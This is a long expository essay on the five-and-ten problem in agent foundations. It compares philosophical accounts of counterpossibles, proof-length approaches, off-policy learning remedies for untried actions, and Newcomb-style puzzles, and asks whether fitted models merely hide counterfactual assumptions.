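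Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible supposition a counterpossible. Counterlogicals, whose suppositions contradict logic, are the extreme case. According to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis's theory, "if A were the case, B would be" is true when B holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which A holds. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds. *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, a paper critical of this result, explains that B then holds at all of them vacuously, since there are none where it fails. So if the agent's taking the $10 is impossible, "if the agent took the $10, it would receive $10" and "if the agent took the $10, it would receive nothing" are both true.

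The result looks wrong in everyday cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) uses the example of Thomas Hobbes, who tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, which mathematicians later proved impossible with ruler and compass. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would be a famous mathematician" sounds true. "If Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have eliminated world hunger" sounds false. Williamson's *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* opens with a similar pair: if whales were fish, they would behave differently, and if whales were fish, they would behave just as they do. The two seem to conflict, but both are true on the standard theory, since whales could not have been fish.

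Timothy Williamson, an Oxford philosopher, accepts this. In *Counterpossibles* he blames the contrary impression on a fallible heuristic. According to *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?* (2026), people judge a counterfactual by supposing its first half and then judging the second half under that supposition. This usually works, but on Williamson's account it goes wrong when the supposition is impossible. The 2026 paper adds that a heuristic's false outputs feel as intuitive as its true ones, so a philosopher who builds a theory on such intuitions may be fitting it to errors. If Williamson is right, the strong sense that the agent would have received $10 is no evidence that the counterlogical has a correct answer.

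Vacuists, who accept the standard result, also have a theoretical reason for doing so. Williamson derives our knowledge of what is possible from our everyday ability to judge counterfactuals, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, his principles require all counterpossibles to be true.

Their opponents, among them Daniel Nolan, add impossible worlds to the theory. Nolan and others treat these worlds as abstract objects, such as sets of sentences that cannot all be true together. The rule about the most similar worlds stays the same, but "if Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have eliminated world hunger" can now be false, because people still go hungry in the most similar impossible world where he squares the circle. The agent would receive $10 in the most similar world where its program outputs 10, provided that this world has the same universe program.

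The theory then needs a ranking of impossible worlds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia lists as an open problem. One candidate world keeps the agent's program but makes a fact of arithmetic false, so the search finds no proof and the agent takes its default. Another keeps arithmetic but breaks the program, so the agent finds the proof and outputs 10 anyway. In the simple universe both pay $10, but a universe whose payoffs depended on arithmetic could pay differently in the two. Ordinary counterfactuals also depend on what one holds fixed. In an example of Quine's, Caesar in command in the Korean War would have used the atom bomb if the topic is his brutality, and catapults if it is his choice of weapons. The topic of a conversation determines what to hold fixed, but an agent's designers have to decide this beforehand.

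Several philosophers who think that some counterpossibles are false still treat all counterlogicals as vacuously true. One reason is that counterlogicals cast doubt on nearly every rule for reasoning with counterfactuals. For example, the rule that if X and Y were both the case, X would be the case becomes doubtful when Y is "a conjunction does not imply its parts". The Stanford Encyclopedia also reports a proposal by Kocurek and Jerzak that avoids this problem by reading a counterlogical as a supposition about words. On this reading, the first half of the counterlogical shifts the meaning of some expression so that it describes a consistent possibility.

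Science might decide the matter if it relied on counterpossibles that are not vacuous. Computability theory seems a likely source of examples. No program can decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts. Theorists accept that if one could, there would also be a program that decides which formulas of first-order logic are valid, but they reject the claim that there would also be one that decides every truth of arithmetic. Dohrn's *The Counterpossibles of Science Versus the Science of Counterpossibles* grants that such a commitment in scientific practice could be a decisive reason to give up the standard view, but criticizes the alleged examples.

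The dispute affects how to describe the agent's error. If Nolan is right, the agent acts on a false counterfactual. If Williamson is right, the counterfactual is true, but every rival counterfactual is true too, and the error is basing a choice on it. On either view, the agent needs some other way to identify the payoff of 10.

### Proof length as a guide

Some decision theorists hoped that proof length would supply the missing ranking. At a MIRI workshop, Garrabrant conjectured that if "A implies B" has a much shorter proof than "A implies not B", then B would be true if A were. This fits the original banknote problem, where proving from the universe program that taking the $10 pays $10 takes a line or two, while proving that it pays $0 requires Löb's theorem. But cousin_it's padded world program gives reason to doubt the conjecture, because padding changes the length of a proof without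 changing what an action pays.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* refutes the conjecture with a universe whose payoff depends on whether Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent:

```
Universe:
    if Agent outputs 1:
        pay 10 if PA is consistent, otherwise pay 0
    otherwise, pay 5

Agent:
    if PA proves "Agent = 1 implies Universe = 10", output 1
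    otherwise, output 2
```

Mathematicians overwhelmingly accept that PA is consistent, so action 1 would pay 10. Yet PA proves that if the agent outputs 1, it gets 0. Within PA, suppose that the agent outputs 1 and does not get 0. It then gets 10, so PA is consistent. The agent outputs 1 only if PA proves "Agent = 1 implies Universe = 10", so there is such a proof. Given that proof, PA also proves that the agent outputs 1, and therefore that the universe pays 10. But the universe pays 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, PA is then inconsistent, which contradicts the supposition.

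PA has no proof of the right answer. If it had one, the agent would output 1, and PA would prove that the universe returns both 10 and 0. So the agent outputs 2 and receives 5. A missing proof has no length to compare, so the post gives a second version, in which the agent searches only for proofs up to some length *n*. The wrong answer then has a proof whose length grows only with the logarithm of *n*. The right answer also has a proof, but it is longer than *n*. Even that proof works only by showing that the answer's condition is false, since it consists of running the agent and observing that it does not output 1.

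According to the post, the problem with the short proof is that it runs "causally backwards". The proof goes from the action to the success of the proof search that would have caused it, and from there to a conclusion about arithmetic. In causal models, the effect of an action is found by cutting the links into it from its causes and following only its effects. Logical facts, according to the post, have no good equivalent of this operation.

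*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to fix the proof-length approach by adding to the axioms whatever one wishes to hold fixed. In its example, the added premises are that PA is consistent and that the agent outputs 1. These premises contradict each other, but deriving the contradiction takes a fairly long proof. "The universe pays 10" follows from them in a few steps, whereas "the universe pays 0" requires a proof of Gödel's theorem. The post turns the two proof lengths into a score between 0 and 1, and the right answer here scores close to 1. It suggests that mathematicians reason similarly about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, since deriving a contradiction from that assumption takes a very long proof. An update at the top of the post reports that a further counterexample defeats this version as well.

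A later post, *Counterfactual Induction*, builds proof length into a variant of the logical inductor so that questions about impossible worlds have well-defined answers. These answers can still be wrong, like the one from the short proof about action 1.

### Another program in the same place

A simple reply is that taking the $10 is impossible only for this particular program, and another program in its place could take the note without contradiction. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a version of this reply. When people first describe the five-and-ten problem, they start with the notes and only then supply an agent, and if one agent does badly they can try another. On this description, the universe has a gap where the agent goes and a payoff for each output that might fill it. Kocurek and Jerzak's reading is similar, since it also replaces the impossible supposition with a possible one.

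If the reply is right, the agent's question does have an estimand, namely the payoff to a program in that position that outputs 10. That payoff is clearly $10. The late stroke patient's treatment is impossible only relative to the guideline, so the two cases look alike again.

Demski and Garrabrant answer that cutting the universe into an agent and a gap is "most of the work". An agent inside the universe does not observe where the cut goes. Nor can it recover the cut by proving theorems about what the universe does. Compare two universes:

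```
Universe A:  pay whatever Agent outputs
Universe B:  pay 5
```

If an agent provably outputs 5, both universes provably pay 5, so that payoff gives no logical reason to prefer one description to the other. But if a program that outputs 10 replaces the agent, the first universe pays 10 and the second pays 5. The value of the note the agent doesn't take therefore depends on how someone wrote the universe down, as well as on what provably happens in it. Deciding what to replace is even harder when the universe contains a second copy of the agent or a prediction of its choice, because that might need replacing too.

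The reply therefore succeeds for an onlooker who already has the universe described as a function from outputs to payoffs, because she has an agreed estimand, knows its value and needs no data. An agent without that function lacks even an agreed estimand.

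## The case that learning from data dissolves the five-and-ten problem

An agent can use its records to fit a function from notes to payoffs. It then evaluates the function at every note on offer and takes the one with the highest result. If this works, the agent never has to suppose that its own program does something it provably does not do, so the five-and-ten problem does not arise. No writer seems to have defended this claim in full, but several have defended parts of it, often in passing.

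### A line through three banknotes

Suppose a learner has taken $1, $5 and $20 notes but never a $10 note. Each paid its face value:

```
face value     payoff
     1            1
     5            5
    20           20
```

The learner assumes that payoff is a straight-line function of face value and finds the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. That line is "payoff equals face value", which fits the records exactly. Offered a $5 note and a $10 note, the learner predicts payoffs of $5 and $10 and takes the $10 note.

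The method also works with noisier records. If the three notes had paid $0.90, $5.20 and $19.80, the best-fitting line would be 0.06 + 0.989 × face value, which gives about $5.01 for the $5 note and $9.95 for the $10 note. The learner only has to rank the notes correctly, so its estimate for the $10 note could be more than $4 too low without changing its choice.

This learner is deterministic. Its program and records guarantee that it takes the $10, so it is logically impossible for it to take the $5. It still assigns a value to taking the $5, because evaluating a function at 5 does not require supposing that the learner takes the $5. Similarly, a restaurant menu lists the price of the soup for a customer who is certain to order the fish.

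The Löb derivation fails at its first step because the learner neither searches for proofs nor acts on them. There is therefore no basis for "if P is provable, then P", where P is the sentence that gives the $10 a payoff of 0, and Löb's theorem cannot be applied without that premise. The learner also avoids division by zero because it never assigns a probability to its own action.

The greedy learner that started with an estimate of $3 for the $10 note stayed on the $5 because it kept a separate average for each note. A fitted line uses every record to value every note. This can rule out what Slivkins and colleagues call a decoy, which here would be an account of the payoffs that could keep the learner on the $5. For example, if the learner assumes that payoff is an unknown positive multiple of face value, every account it considers makes the $10 note the better one.

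The choice does not depend on payoffs following a straight line. If a larger note never pays less than a smaller one, the $10 note pays between $5 and $20, so the learner cannot do worse by taking it than by taking the $5 note. The learner could instead assume a limit on how fast payoffs change, say $1.20 for each dollar of face value. The $10 note then pays at least 20 − 12 = $8, because it is ten dollars below the $20 note, and at most 5 + 6 = $11, because it is five dollars above the $5 note. Even a learner that goes by the worst case therefore takes the $10, as it would with any limit below $1.50 per dollar.

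### Blaming the logical "if"

Some participants in the debate argue that the designer wants the agent to predict what would happen if it took the $10, but the agent in *Embedded Agency* instead looks for a proof of a logical "if" sentence. A proof search can handle such a sentence, but this method fails when the agent can determine what it will do. On this view, the five-and-ten problem is a defect of one kind of design, and almost any other way of valuing actions would avoid it.

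An evidential agent that is certain of taking the $5 also fails, although it uses conditional probabilities and no logical "if". The diagnosis seems right if it is broadened to cover both agents, which derive the value of an action from their beliefs about whether they will take it. The fitted line does not use such beliefs. But if most designs avoid the problem, the fact that the line avoids it is weak evidence that it handles counterfactuals well in general.

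In the web post *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski considers a theory that would allow such separate valuations. He compares it to probability theory, which lets people start with any coherent beliefs. On this "subjective" theory of counterfactuals, an agent may likewise start with almost any beliefs about what its actions would lead to. The main constraint is that when the agent takes an action, its belief about that action must match what happened. An agent that expects nothing from the $10 note can refute that belief by taking the note.

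Demski applies the theory to a related puzzle, Troll Bridge. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying put. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as a flaw in its logic, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. Agents that rely on proofs or conditional probabilities conclude, by an argument from Löb's theorem, that crossing ends badly, so they never cross. The argument assumes that an agent that has proved crossing is bad will not cross. This assumption fails if the agent holds its counterfactual values separately from its proofs, because it may still expect 10 from crossing after proving that crossing is bad. The face-value learner avoids the $5 in the same way.

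He does not accept the theory in its most permissive form. He argues that a bookmaker could devise bets that exploit any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, so the two should agree in real situations even if the agent does not compute one from the other. The face-value learner meets this requirement for the note it takes, because it expects $10 and gets $10. The two kinds of expectation differ in Newcomblike problems, where the payoff depends on a prediction of the agent's choice, but the choice between the two notes, as stated, involves no predictor.

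### Learners that discard what fails

In the discussion under *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski concedes more. He finds it quite plausible that reinforcement learners, which learn from rewards what actions to take, have no trouble with Troll Bridge because they "eventually kick out any models/hypotheses which fail Troll Bridge".

He also doubts that anyone can pose an interesting version of the puzzle for a learner that does not "respect logic". An agent respects logic, in his sense, if it gives probability 1 to whatever it has proved and 0 to whatever it has refuted. In the obvious translation of the puzzle, the troll blows up the bridge whenever the learner crosses as an experiment, which strikes him as merely unfair. He does not call such a learner defective, and says he could not produce a decision problem on which it would do badly because it fails to respect logic.

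These remarks are about Troll Bridge, so applying them to the banknotes is an extension. A learner that began with the hypotheses "every note pays $5" and "every note pays half its face value" would drop both after taking a $1 note. A hypothesis that is wrong only about the $10 note would survive until the learner took one. In the post itself, Demski says that an agent should be able to "learn 5&10 correctly by simply experimenting", but he lists this as a requirement for a good theory.

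He adds that learning algorithms might succeed without giving any insight into the correct reasoning. He expects a very capable reinforcement learner to use logical reasoning internally, even if its training algorithm contains none, and one could then ask how that reasoning gets past the puzzle. This is a fair reservation about explanation, but the learner has still taken the right note.

Another of Demski's points is harder for the face-value learner to answer. An agent can escape the Löb argument by being a little careless about logic, but he distrusts this escape because more careful reasoning would then lead to worse decisions. The face-value learner has a similar problem, since it would take a particular $10 note even if shown a proof that the note was counterfeit. Its designer could let it use proofs about banknotes and ignore proofs about its own program, but would have to tell it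 which proofs are which. This is easy for banknotes but harder when the payoff depends on a program that resembles the learner's own.

### The appeal to a regular world

The line gives a value at 10, where the learner has no record. The usual defence is that the world is regular, so a simple pattern that holds in observed cases will tend to hold in the next one.

A simplicity prior makes this precise. It assigns each hypothesis a starting probability that halves with every extra bit in its shortest description. Compare "every note pays its face value" with "every note pays its face value, except the $10, which pays nothing". Both fit the records, so the records do not change their relative odds. If the exception takes eight more bits to describe, the second hypothesis has 1/256 of the probability of the first. With only these two in play, the expected payoff of the $10 note is

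```
10 × 256/257  =  about $9.96
```

Even if the exception added only one bit of complexity, the expected payoff of taking the $10 would be $10 × 2/3, or about $6.67, so the learner would still take it. Many other functions fit the three records, and only the prior distinguishes among them.

Regularity also helps explain why people are not paralysed by everything they have never tried. People face the problem of untried actions every day, and so do ordinary reinforcement learners, even when no self-reference is involved. Nobody tests whether the laws of physics still hold before getting out of bed. A learner that took nothing for granted would have to run such tests, and some would be dangerous.

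But people do sometimes have to experiment, so regularity cannot be the whole explanation. They also rely on evidence that others gathered. Parents tell a child that a stove is hot, and evolution probably supplied some sense of how solid objects behave. In the analyst's terms, these sources add records from someone else's logging policy, which may have taken actions the learner never took. A record of another person receiving $10 for the $10 note did not help the proof-searching agent, but it is the kind of data the analyst needs to fit the line.

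Demski suggests a similar source of evidence in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. A human supervisor could tell an agent what would have happened if it had taken a different action. The supervisor could comment only on the agent's expectations that look very wrong, such as a value of $0 for the $10 note. Demski cautions that people are not good at giving feedback as numerical rewards, and are worse at judging the total future value of an action.

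### Three remedies for missing actions

Statisticians have had to value untried actions. Sachdeva and colleagues, who showed how the inverse-propensity formula fails on unsupported actions, compare three remedies. Suppose the logging policy took $1 and $5 notes equally often, and the target policy would take $5 and $10 notes equally often. The target policy is worth $7.50.

An analyst can use the log to estimate the share of the target policy's choices that fall on unsupported actions, without listing those actions. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that, on average, this share and the average weight of the records add up to 1. Here the records of $1 notes have weight 0 and those of $5 notes have weight 0.5/0.5 = 1, so the average weight is 0.5, and the share is also 0.5.

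One remedy is to restrict the actions. The analyst removes every unsupported action from the target policy and scales up the probabilities of the rest, which turns the policy into "always take the $5". The formula then gives $5, the correct value of the changed policy. This needs no assumption about the $10 note, but the resulting policy can never take it. The remedy also requires the old logging rule for every new case, which becomes burdensome once a system has gone through several generations of rules.

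Another remedy is to extrapolate the rewards. The analyst adds a predicted reward for each unsupported action, weighted by the target policy's chance of taking it. She may use the lowest possible reward, or a prediction from a model fitted to the log. A line through the $1 and $5 records gives $10 for the missing note:

```
formula alone:               0.5 × 5               =  $2.50
lowest possible reward, $0:  0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0     =  $2.50
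fitted line:                 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 10    =  $7.50
```

The cautious version assumes only that no reward falls below $0. It assigns the $10 note a value of $0, which would keep an agent taking the $5, as the false proof did. The fitted version depends on the model being right about actions it has no data on. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that its bias equals the model's average error on those unsupported actions, weighted by how often the target policy takes them. If the line had predicted $8 for the $10 note, the estimate would have been 0.5 × $2 = $1 too low.

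The remaining remedy, which they recommend, is to restrict the policies to those that put only a limited share of their choices on unsupported actions. With a limit of 10 percent and rewards between $0 and $20, the formula can leave out at most $2. In practice, they enforce the limit by adding a constant *k* to every recorded reward and trying several values of *k*.

This remedy implicitly predicts the same reward for every untried action. Since the average weight is 1 minus the unsupported share, adding *k* to the recorded rewards ranks policies exactly as if every unsupported action had a reward of −*k*. To prefer the $10 to the $5, the learner would need to score untried notes above 5, and it would then also prefer an untried $2 note to the $5. Of the three remedies, only extrapolation with a fitted model can pick out the $10 note for the right reason.

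### How the remedies performed

Sachdeva and colleagues tested the remedies in 2020 on two datasets. On CIFAR10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, the learner's action was to choose a label for an image, and the log recorded only the result for that label. The other dataset recorded credit-card transactions, and the researchers designated some of its features as actions and rewards. They trained neural networks as logging policies and set any action probability below 1 percent to zero. They made the policies more or less decisive to vary the proportion of unsupported actions from none to about 80 percent. On CIFAR10, 80 percent means that the logging policy would never try about eight of the ten labels on a typical image. The researchers averaged the results over five runs.

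The inverse-propensity formula alone got worse on both datasets as support shrank. It did much worse still when the credit-card rewards ranged from −1 to 0 instead of from 0 to 1. Restricting the actions also performed poorly, probably because it often removed the best action, and it gained least from additional data. Extrapolating from a fitted model tended to beat assuming the worst.

The comparison also included direct modelling, which fits a model to the log and takes the action with the highest predicted reward, as the face-value learner does. It did well on both datasets. On the credit-card data it beat the formula with extrapolated rewards, apparently because the model ranked actions better than it predicted their rewards. Errors in the predicted rewards affected direct modelling less because it only compares predictions with one another, while the formula mixes them with recorded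 rewards.

The restricted-policy method and a combined method, doubly robust estimation, performed well on both datasets. The combined method predicts a reward for every action and corrects the predictions with records where there are any. For the restricted-policy method, Sachdeva and colleagues report CIFAR10 results under several ways of choosing *k*. When the logging policy left 43 percent of actions untried, the learned policy scored 88.4 percent with their preferred way of choosing *k*. With 81 percent untried, it scored 84.7 percent, against 85.2 percent when the choice of *k* used the full correct answers. (Their caption labels these figures error rates, but the figures fall as the task gets harder, so they must be accuracies.)

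Sachdeva and colleagues then damaged the models by training them on only some of the input features. With about 80 percent of actions untried, direct modelling, extrapolation and the combined method all became substantially worse as the models lost features. The restricted-policy method was unaffected because it uses no reward model. None of the model-based methods can detect when its model is wrong about unsupported actions, so Sachdeva and colleagues prefer to restrict policies when the model is in doubt.

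These results support the case for learning, but the learner's task was easier than in the banknote problem. Even if the logging policy never labelled a particular image "dog", it gave that label to similar images, so the log almost certainly contains some evidence about every label. The learner with the banknotes has no record of the $10 note in any circumstances and must generalise from other notes. The experiments also involved only one choice at a time. In tasks with many steps, an error in one extrapolated value can spread to others, and Sachdeva and colleagues observe that most methods for such tasks are very conservative about extrapolation.

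Later work has looked for weaker assumptions. Tamano's DOLCE (2025) uses a person's circumstances at more than one time. A patient whom the guideline excludes today may have had the same readings last month as patients who later received the treatment. The method can use this shared past to make up for the missing overlap, but it still needs other assumptions, including one about the accuracy of a fitted reward model.

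### A program that takes the $10

If the face-value learner takes the agent's place in Demski and Garrabrant's universe, with its three records stored in its code, it outputs 10 and the universe pays 10. Anyone who reads the code can prove this in advance, and the learner would still output 10 if given the proof.

The one-line program "output 10" would also take the $10, so getting this one choice right shows little. But that program would choose wrongly between a $10 note and a $50 note, whereas the learner would take the $50 without any change to its code. The learner would choose correctly between any two notes as long as they paid their face value. Its designer would not need to rank impossible worlds, decide whether Nolan or Williamson is right about them, or find a measure of proof length that matches what an action would bring. So an agent can take the $10, for a reason that carries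 over to other choices, without a theory of counterlogicals.

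## The case that extrapolation only hides the counterfactual in the model

The face-value learner takes the $10 because its designer gave it a function that assigns a payoff to every note, whether or not the learner takes it. In the discussion under *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski counts an agent's value for an action as a counterfactual if that value stays well defined when the agent knows it will not take the action. The fitted line meets this test, since the learner values the $5 note at $5 even though anyone can prove from its code that it will not take that note. On this view, the learner has counterfactuals like any other agent, and they come from whoever chose the form of the model.

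### Rival fits of the same records

The rule "every note pays its face value, except the $10, which pays nothing" fits the three records as well as plain face value does. A learner that uses it takes the $5, as the agent with the false proof does. Records of $50 or $100 notes would not distinguish the two rules, because both predict the same payoffs for those notes.

This rule looks contrived because it contains an exception, but a smooth curve can do the same work. Let *x* be the face value:

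```
payoff = x + (x − 1)(x − 5)(x − 20) / 45
```

The product of the three brackets is zero at 1, 5 and 20, so the curve fits every record. At 10 the product is 9 × 5 × (−10) = −450. Dividing by 45 gives −10, so the payoff is 10 − 10 = 0. Replacing 45 with another number changes the payoff for the $10 note, which can be made as high or as low as one likes.

The simplicity prior favoured plain face value by 256 to 1 because the exception lengthened the description, but the length of a description depends on the language. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this in the 1950s with the invented word "grue", which applies to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to other things if they are blue. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Similarly, a designer could give the learner's language a single symbol for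 "face value, but nothing for a ten". Plain face value would then need the extra clause. If that clause took eight bits, the expected payoff of the $10 note would be 10 × 1/257, or about 4 cents, and the learner would take the $5.

The usual answer is that the choice of programming language matters less as records accumulate, because a translator of fixed length can convert any general-purpose language into any other. This is true only of records that help distinguish the hypotheses, and here the only such record is of a $10 note.

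Features, the properties by which a learner describes its options, decide the matter in a more ordinary way. Each of the following learners fits the three records without error:

```
how the learner describes a note       value of $5   value of $10   takes
face value, on a straight line              5             10         $10
first digit of the face value               5              1         $5
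a separate weight for each note,
    all starting at 0                       5              0         $5
```

The second learner treats the $10 note like the $1 note because both begin with a 1. The third uses ordinary curve fitting and gets payoffs of 5 and 0, the same pair as in the false proof.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, prove a general version of the third case for Q-learning, a method that estimates the total reward to expect after each action in each situation. If the learner keeps a separate table entry for every pair of situation and action, and trains on a fixed set of records, its estimates converge to the right values for a different problem. In that problem, every unrecorded action ends the game with a reward equal to the number the designer entered for it at the start. The starting entry for the $10 note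 therefore determines the choice, as it did for the greedy learner.

A sensible designer would not describe banknotes by their first digit, because designers know about money. The three records don't contain that knowledge.

### Two hypotheses about Newcomb's problem

Sometimes knowledge of the world leaves the choice of model open too. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take a large box alone ("one-boxing") or the large box and a small one ("two-boxing"). In Demski's version the small box holds $1. The large box holds $10 if a perfect predictor foresaw that the agent would one-box, and otherwise nothing. Demski compares two hypotheses about what each choice would pay, where *p* is the probability that the agent one-boxes:

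```
                        one-boxing     two-boxing
physical hypothesis        10p          1 + 10p
logical hypothesis         10           1
```

On the physical hypothesis, the predictor has already filled the large box or left it empty, and the choice cannot change that. The large box is worth 10*p* on average, and taking the small one as well adds a dollar. On the logical hypothesis, the contents match the choice.

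For an agent that always two-boxes, *p* is 0. Both hypotheses then predict $1 for two-boxing, which is what the agent receives in every round, so its log fits both however many rounds it plays. They differ on one-boxing, for which the physical hypothesis predicts $0 and the logical one predicts $10.

Records from many different agents leave the same gap. Say half of them one-boxed and received $10, and half two-boxed and received $1. An analyst who models the payoff as a function of the choice alone predicts $10 for one-boxing and $1 for two-boxing, and so recommends one-boxing. A colleague who includes the contents of the large box can model the payoff as those contents plus $1 for taking both boxes. This model also fits every record, but the colleague recommends two-boxing. To separate the models, they would need a record of someone who took both boxes and found the large one full, or who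 took only the large one and found it empty. A perfect predictor rules out both. In statistical terms, the overlap condition fails because two-boxing has probability zero in every round with a full box.

### How the physical hypothesis can stay dominant

Demski argues that supporters of the logical hypothesis may never profit from its more accurate predictions, so the physical hypothesis may not lose ground even when the agent is hard to predict. At *p* = 0.5, the physical hypothesis predicts 5 for one-boxing and 6 for two-boxing, while the agent always receives 10 or 1. The logical hypothesis predicts the payoff of the chosen action exactly.

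He imagines the hypotheses as traders in a logical inductor, the market in sentences from the second section, with added contracts on what each action would pay. These contracts remain open even when the agent does something else. Suppose most of the money backs the physical hypothesis, so that the market prices one-boxing at 5 and two-boxing at 6. A trader who accepts the logical hypothesis buys the first contract and sells the second. The agent one-boxes and receives 10, so the trader gains 5 on the first contract. But the agent's one-boxing shows that the large box was full, so on the physical hypothesis two-boxing would have paid 11. The price of the second contract rises from 6 to 11, and the trader loses 5 on it, which cancels the gain.

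```
agent one-boxes:   one-boxing  5 → 10  (gain 5)    two-boxing  6 → 11  (loss 5)
agent two-boxes:   two-boxing  6 → 1   (gain 5)    one-boxing  5 → 0   (loss 5)
```

The agent did not two-box in that round, so nothing ever happens that would bring the price of 11 down, and the belief "I would have got 11" can last forever. Demski presents this as an argument still to be checked, and asks whether a cleverer strategy could make money for the logical side.

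If bets on the untaken action were refunded, the trader would keep his gain of 5, and the physical side would lose money in every round that was hard to predict. This is the reverse of Garrabrant's market, where refunds protected the trader who undervalued the $10. Demski would like bets with refunds here, but the ordinary kind, built out of shares in sentences, is affected by proofs about the agent's action and so fails on Troll Bridge. He leaves designing a kind that avoids this problem as an open question.

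Eisenstat once defended an agent that keeps believing the physical hypothesis. Such an agent one-boxes only as an experiment, since it thinks two-boxing always pays a dollar more. It could consistently believe that the predictor rewards experiments with $10 but would leave the box empty if the agent one-boxed for the money. Demski accepts that nobody could learn the truth in a world like that. But he objects to a learning rule that treats every world that way, because it also stops the agent from learning in worlds where experiments would reveal the truth.

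### The action as a free input

The learner's function takes the note as an input, and someone must decide what that input includes and what stays fixed outside it. Demski and Garrabrant's point about the universe with a gap for the agent therefore applies to fitted models too, because making the action an input already separates the agent from its world.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, takes this approach to its limit. As Demski and Garrabrant describe it, AIXI considers every program that might be producing its observations and gives shorter programs more weight. Each program takes AIXI's actions as input and returns observations and rewards, so AIXI can work out the reward for any sequence of actions, including those it will never carry out. It picks the sequence with the highest weighted average reward. It doesn't need to condition on its own action or prove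 anything about itself. But none of the worlds it considers contains AIXI, because those worlds are all computable and AIXI is not.

An agent inside the world may find that its program runs in more than one place. Suppose an exact copy of the agent faces the same two notes at the same moment, and the agent receives a bonus of $6 whenever the copy takes the $5. Both have always taken the $5, so the agent has always received $11. Two functions fit this record:

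```
                                     take the $5     take the $10
only the agent's choice varies       5 + 6 = 11      10 + 6 = 16
the copy's choice varies with it     5 + 6 = 11      10 + 0 = 10
```

An agent with the first function takes the $10, expecting $16. Its copy also takes the $10, so there is no bonus and the agent receives $10. This result does not refute the function, because the agent can attribute the missing bonus to the copy's switch. With the copy now taking the $10, the first function gives 10 for the $10 note and 5 for the $5 note, so the agent keeps taking the $10 and earns a dollar less per round than before.

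### Replacing the choice by hand

A repair for the agent in *Embedded Agency* makes the separation explicit. The agent no longer looks for proofs about what follows if it outputs 10. It builds a second program that outputs 10 in this one situation and otherwise behaves like the original, then asks what the universe pays to that program:

```
search for a proof of
    "Universe(Agent with its output set to 5)  = x, and
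     Universe(Agent with its output set to 10) = y"
```

The universe now takes a program as its input. The sentence contains no conditional with a false antecedent, so the problem from Löb's theorem does not arise. It takes a line or two to prove that the modified programs receive $5 and $10, and a consistent system cannot also prove that the second receives $0. The agent takes the $10 regardless of which action is the default or the order in which it searches.

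The repair also resembles the way people deliberate. A professor who wonders what would happen if he slashed his own tyres could reason that he is a sensible man, so he would have done it for an excellent reason, perhaps to escape an event he was dreading. This inference from the evidence is sound, but it doesn't tell him whether he should slash them. To decide that, he does better to imagine himself as he is, but with four flat tyres.

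The standard objection is that this replacement is a causal intervention, which does not change the causes of the action. In Newcomb's problem the prediction came before the choice, so intervening on the choice does not change what is in the large box. The agent gets the same values as under the physical hypothesis, takes both boxes and receives $1.

Whether this objection holds depends on how the universe program is written. If the predictor reads a stored copy of the original agent, replacing the agent does not change the prediction, and the objection holds. If the universe passes the program it receives to both the predictor and the boxes, the modified programs receive 10 and 1, and the agent one-boxes. The repair is compatible with either version, so whoever writes the universe program chooses between them without appearing to take a position on counterfactuals.

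Passing the modified program to everyone can also go wrong. Suppose two programs read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. The first cooperates only if its doing so causes the other to cooperate, so it defects against a program that cooperates unconditionally. The second evaluates its options by replacement. To find out what would happen if it cooperated, it submits a version of itself with its output set to "cooperate", and the first program defects against this version too. The second program concludes that its opponent will defect whatever it does, and so it defects. Assuming that other agents never distinguish between a program that deliberates and one that has committed itself in advance would avoid this problem, but that is a substantial assumption, since an agent that can read source code can easily tell the two apart.

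### Explaining counterfactuals with counterfactuals

Some participants in this debate think that no amount of work on models will remove the counterfactual, because one can explain counterfactuals only by using others. The argument begins by rejecting David Lewis's view that other possible worlds are as real as ours. If Lewis is wrong, counterfactuals are at least partly a human construction. They may be so basic to human thought that people can only describe them from the inside, or they may be a tool that people adopted because it is useful. To show that a tool is useful, one has to imagine having adopted a different one and compare how each would perform in various circumstances, and both steps are counterfactual.

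The three records do not single out the straight line, so a designer defends the face-value learner with claims about learners nobody built and offers nobody made. The designer says that a learner with the face-value feature would do well if the notes were different, or that one with the first-digit feature would have done badly.

An obvious reply is that needing counterfactuals to justify a practice is different from needing them to understand it. A computer can follow rules for manipulating counterfactual sentences without grasping the concept. Defenders of the circularity argument respond that even a rule such as "given this string, do that" covers inputs that never arrive. Other critics see the circle as a case of a familiar one, since any attempt to justify a standard of justification must start from some standard. This reply seems more damaging, because if the circle affects all reasoning,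 it gives no particular reason to distrust fitted models. It does, however, undercut the hope that they explain what a counterfactual is.

### Which assumptions later evidence could overturn

A defender of learning can reply that the same is true of induction in general. No finite set of records implies anything about the next case without an assumption, yet people do not conclude that physicists merely hide their predictions in their models. On this view, the banknote learner should not be held to a higher standard.

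One answer is that the usual guarantees for induction do not cover untaken actions. Demski and Garrabrant describe the best known of these guarantees, which limits how much total predictive accuracy a Bayesian learner can lose relative to any hypothesis it considers. The limit depends on the probability the learner initially gave that hypothesis. A learner that starts with a probability of 1/257 for plain face value will lose at most about eight bits of accuracy to that hypothesis, however long it runs. But the guarantee covers only predictions of what the learner observes. A learner that expects nothing from the $10 note takes the $5 and receives $5, exactly as plain face value predicts. It loses no predictive accuracy, yet it gives up $5 in every round. Demski and Garrabrant note that the existing results about AIXI's choices, unlike those about its predictions, also require the true world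 to be among the hypotheses.

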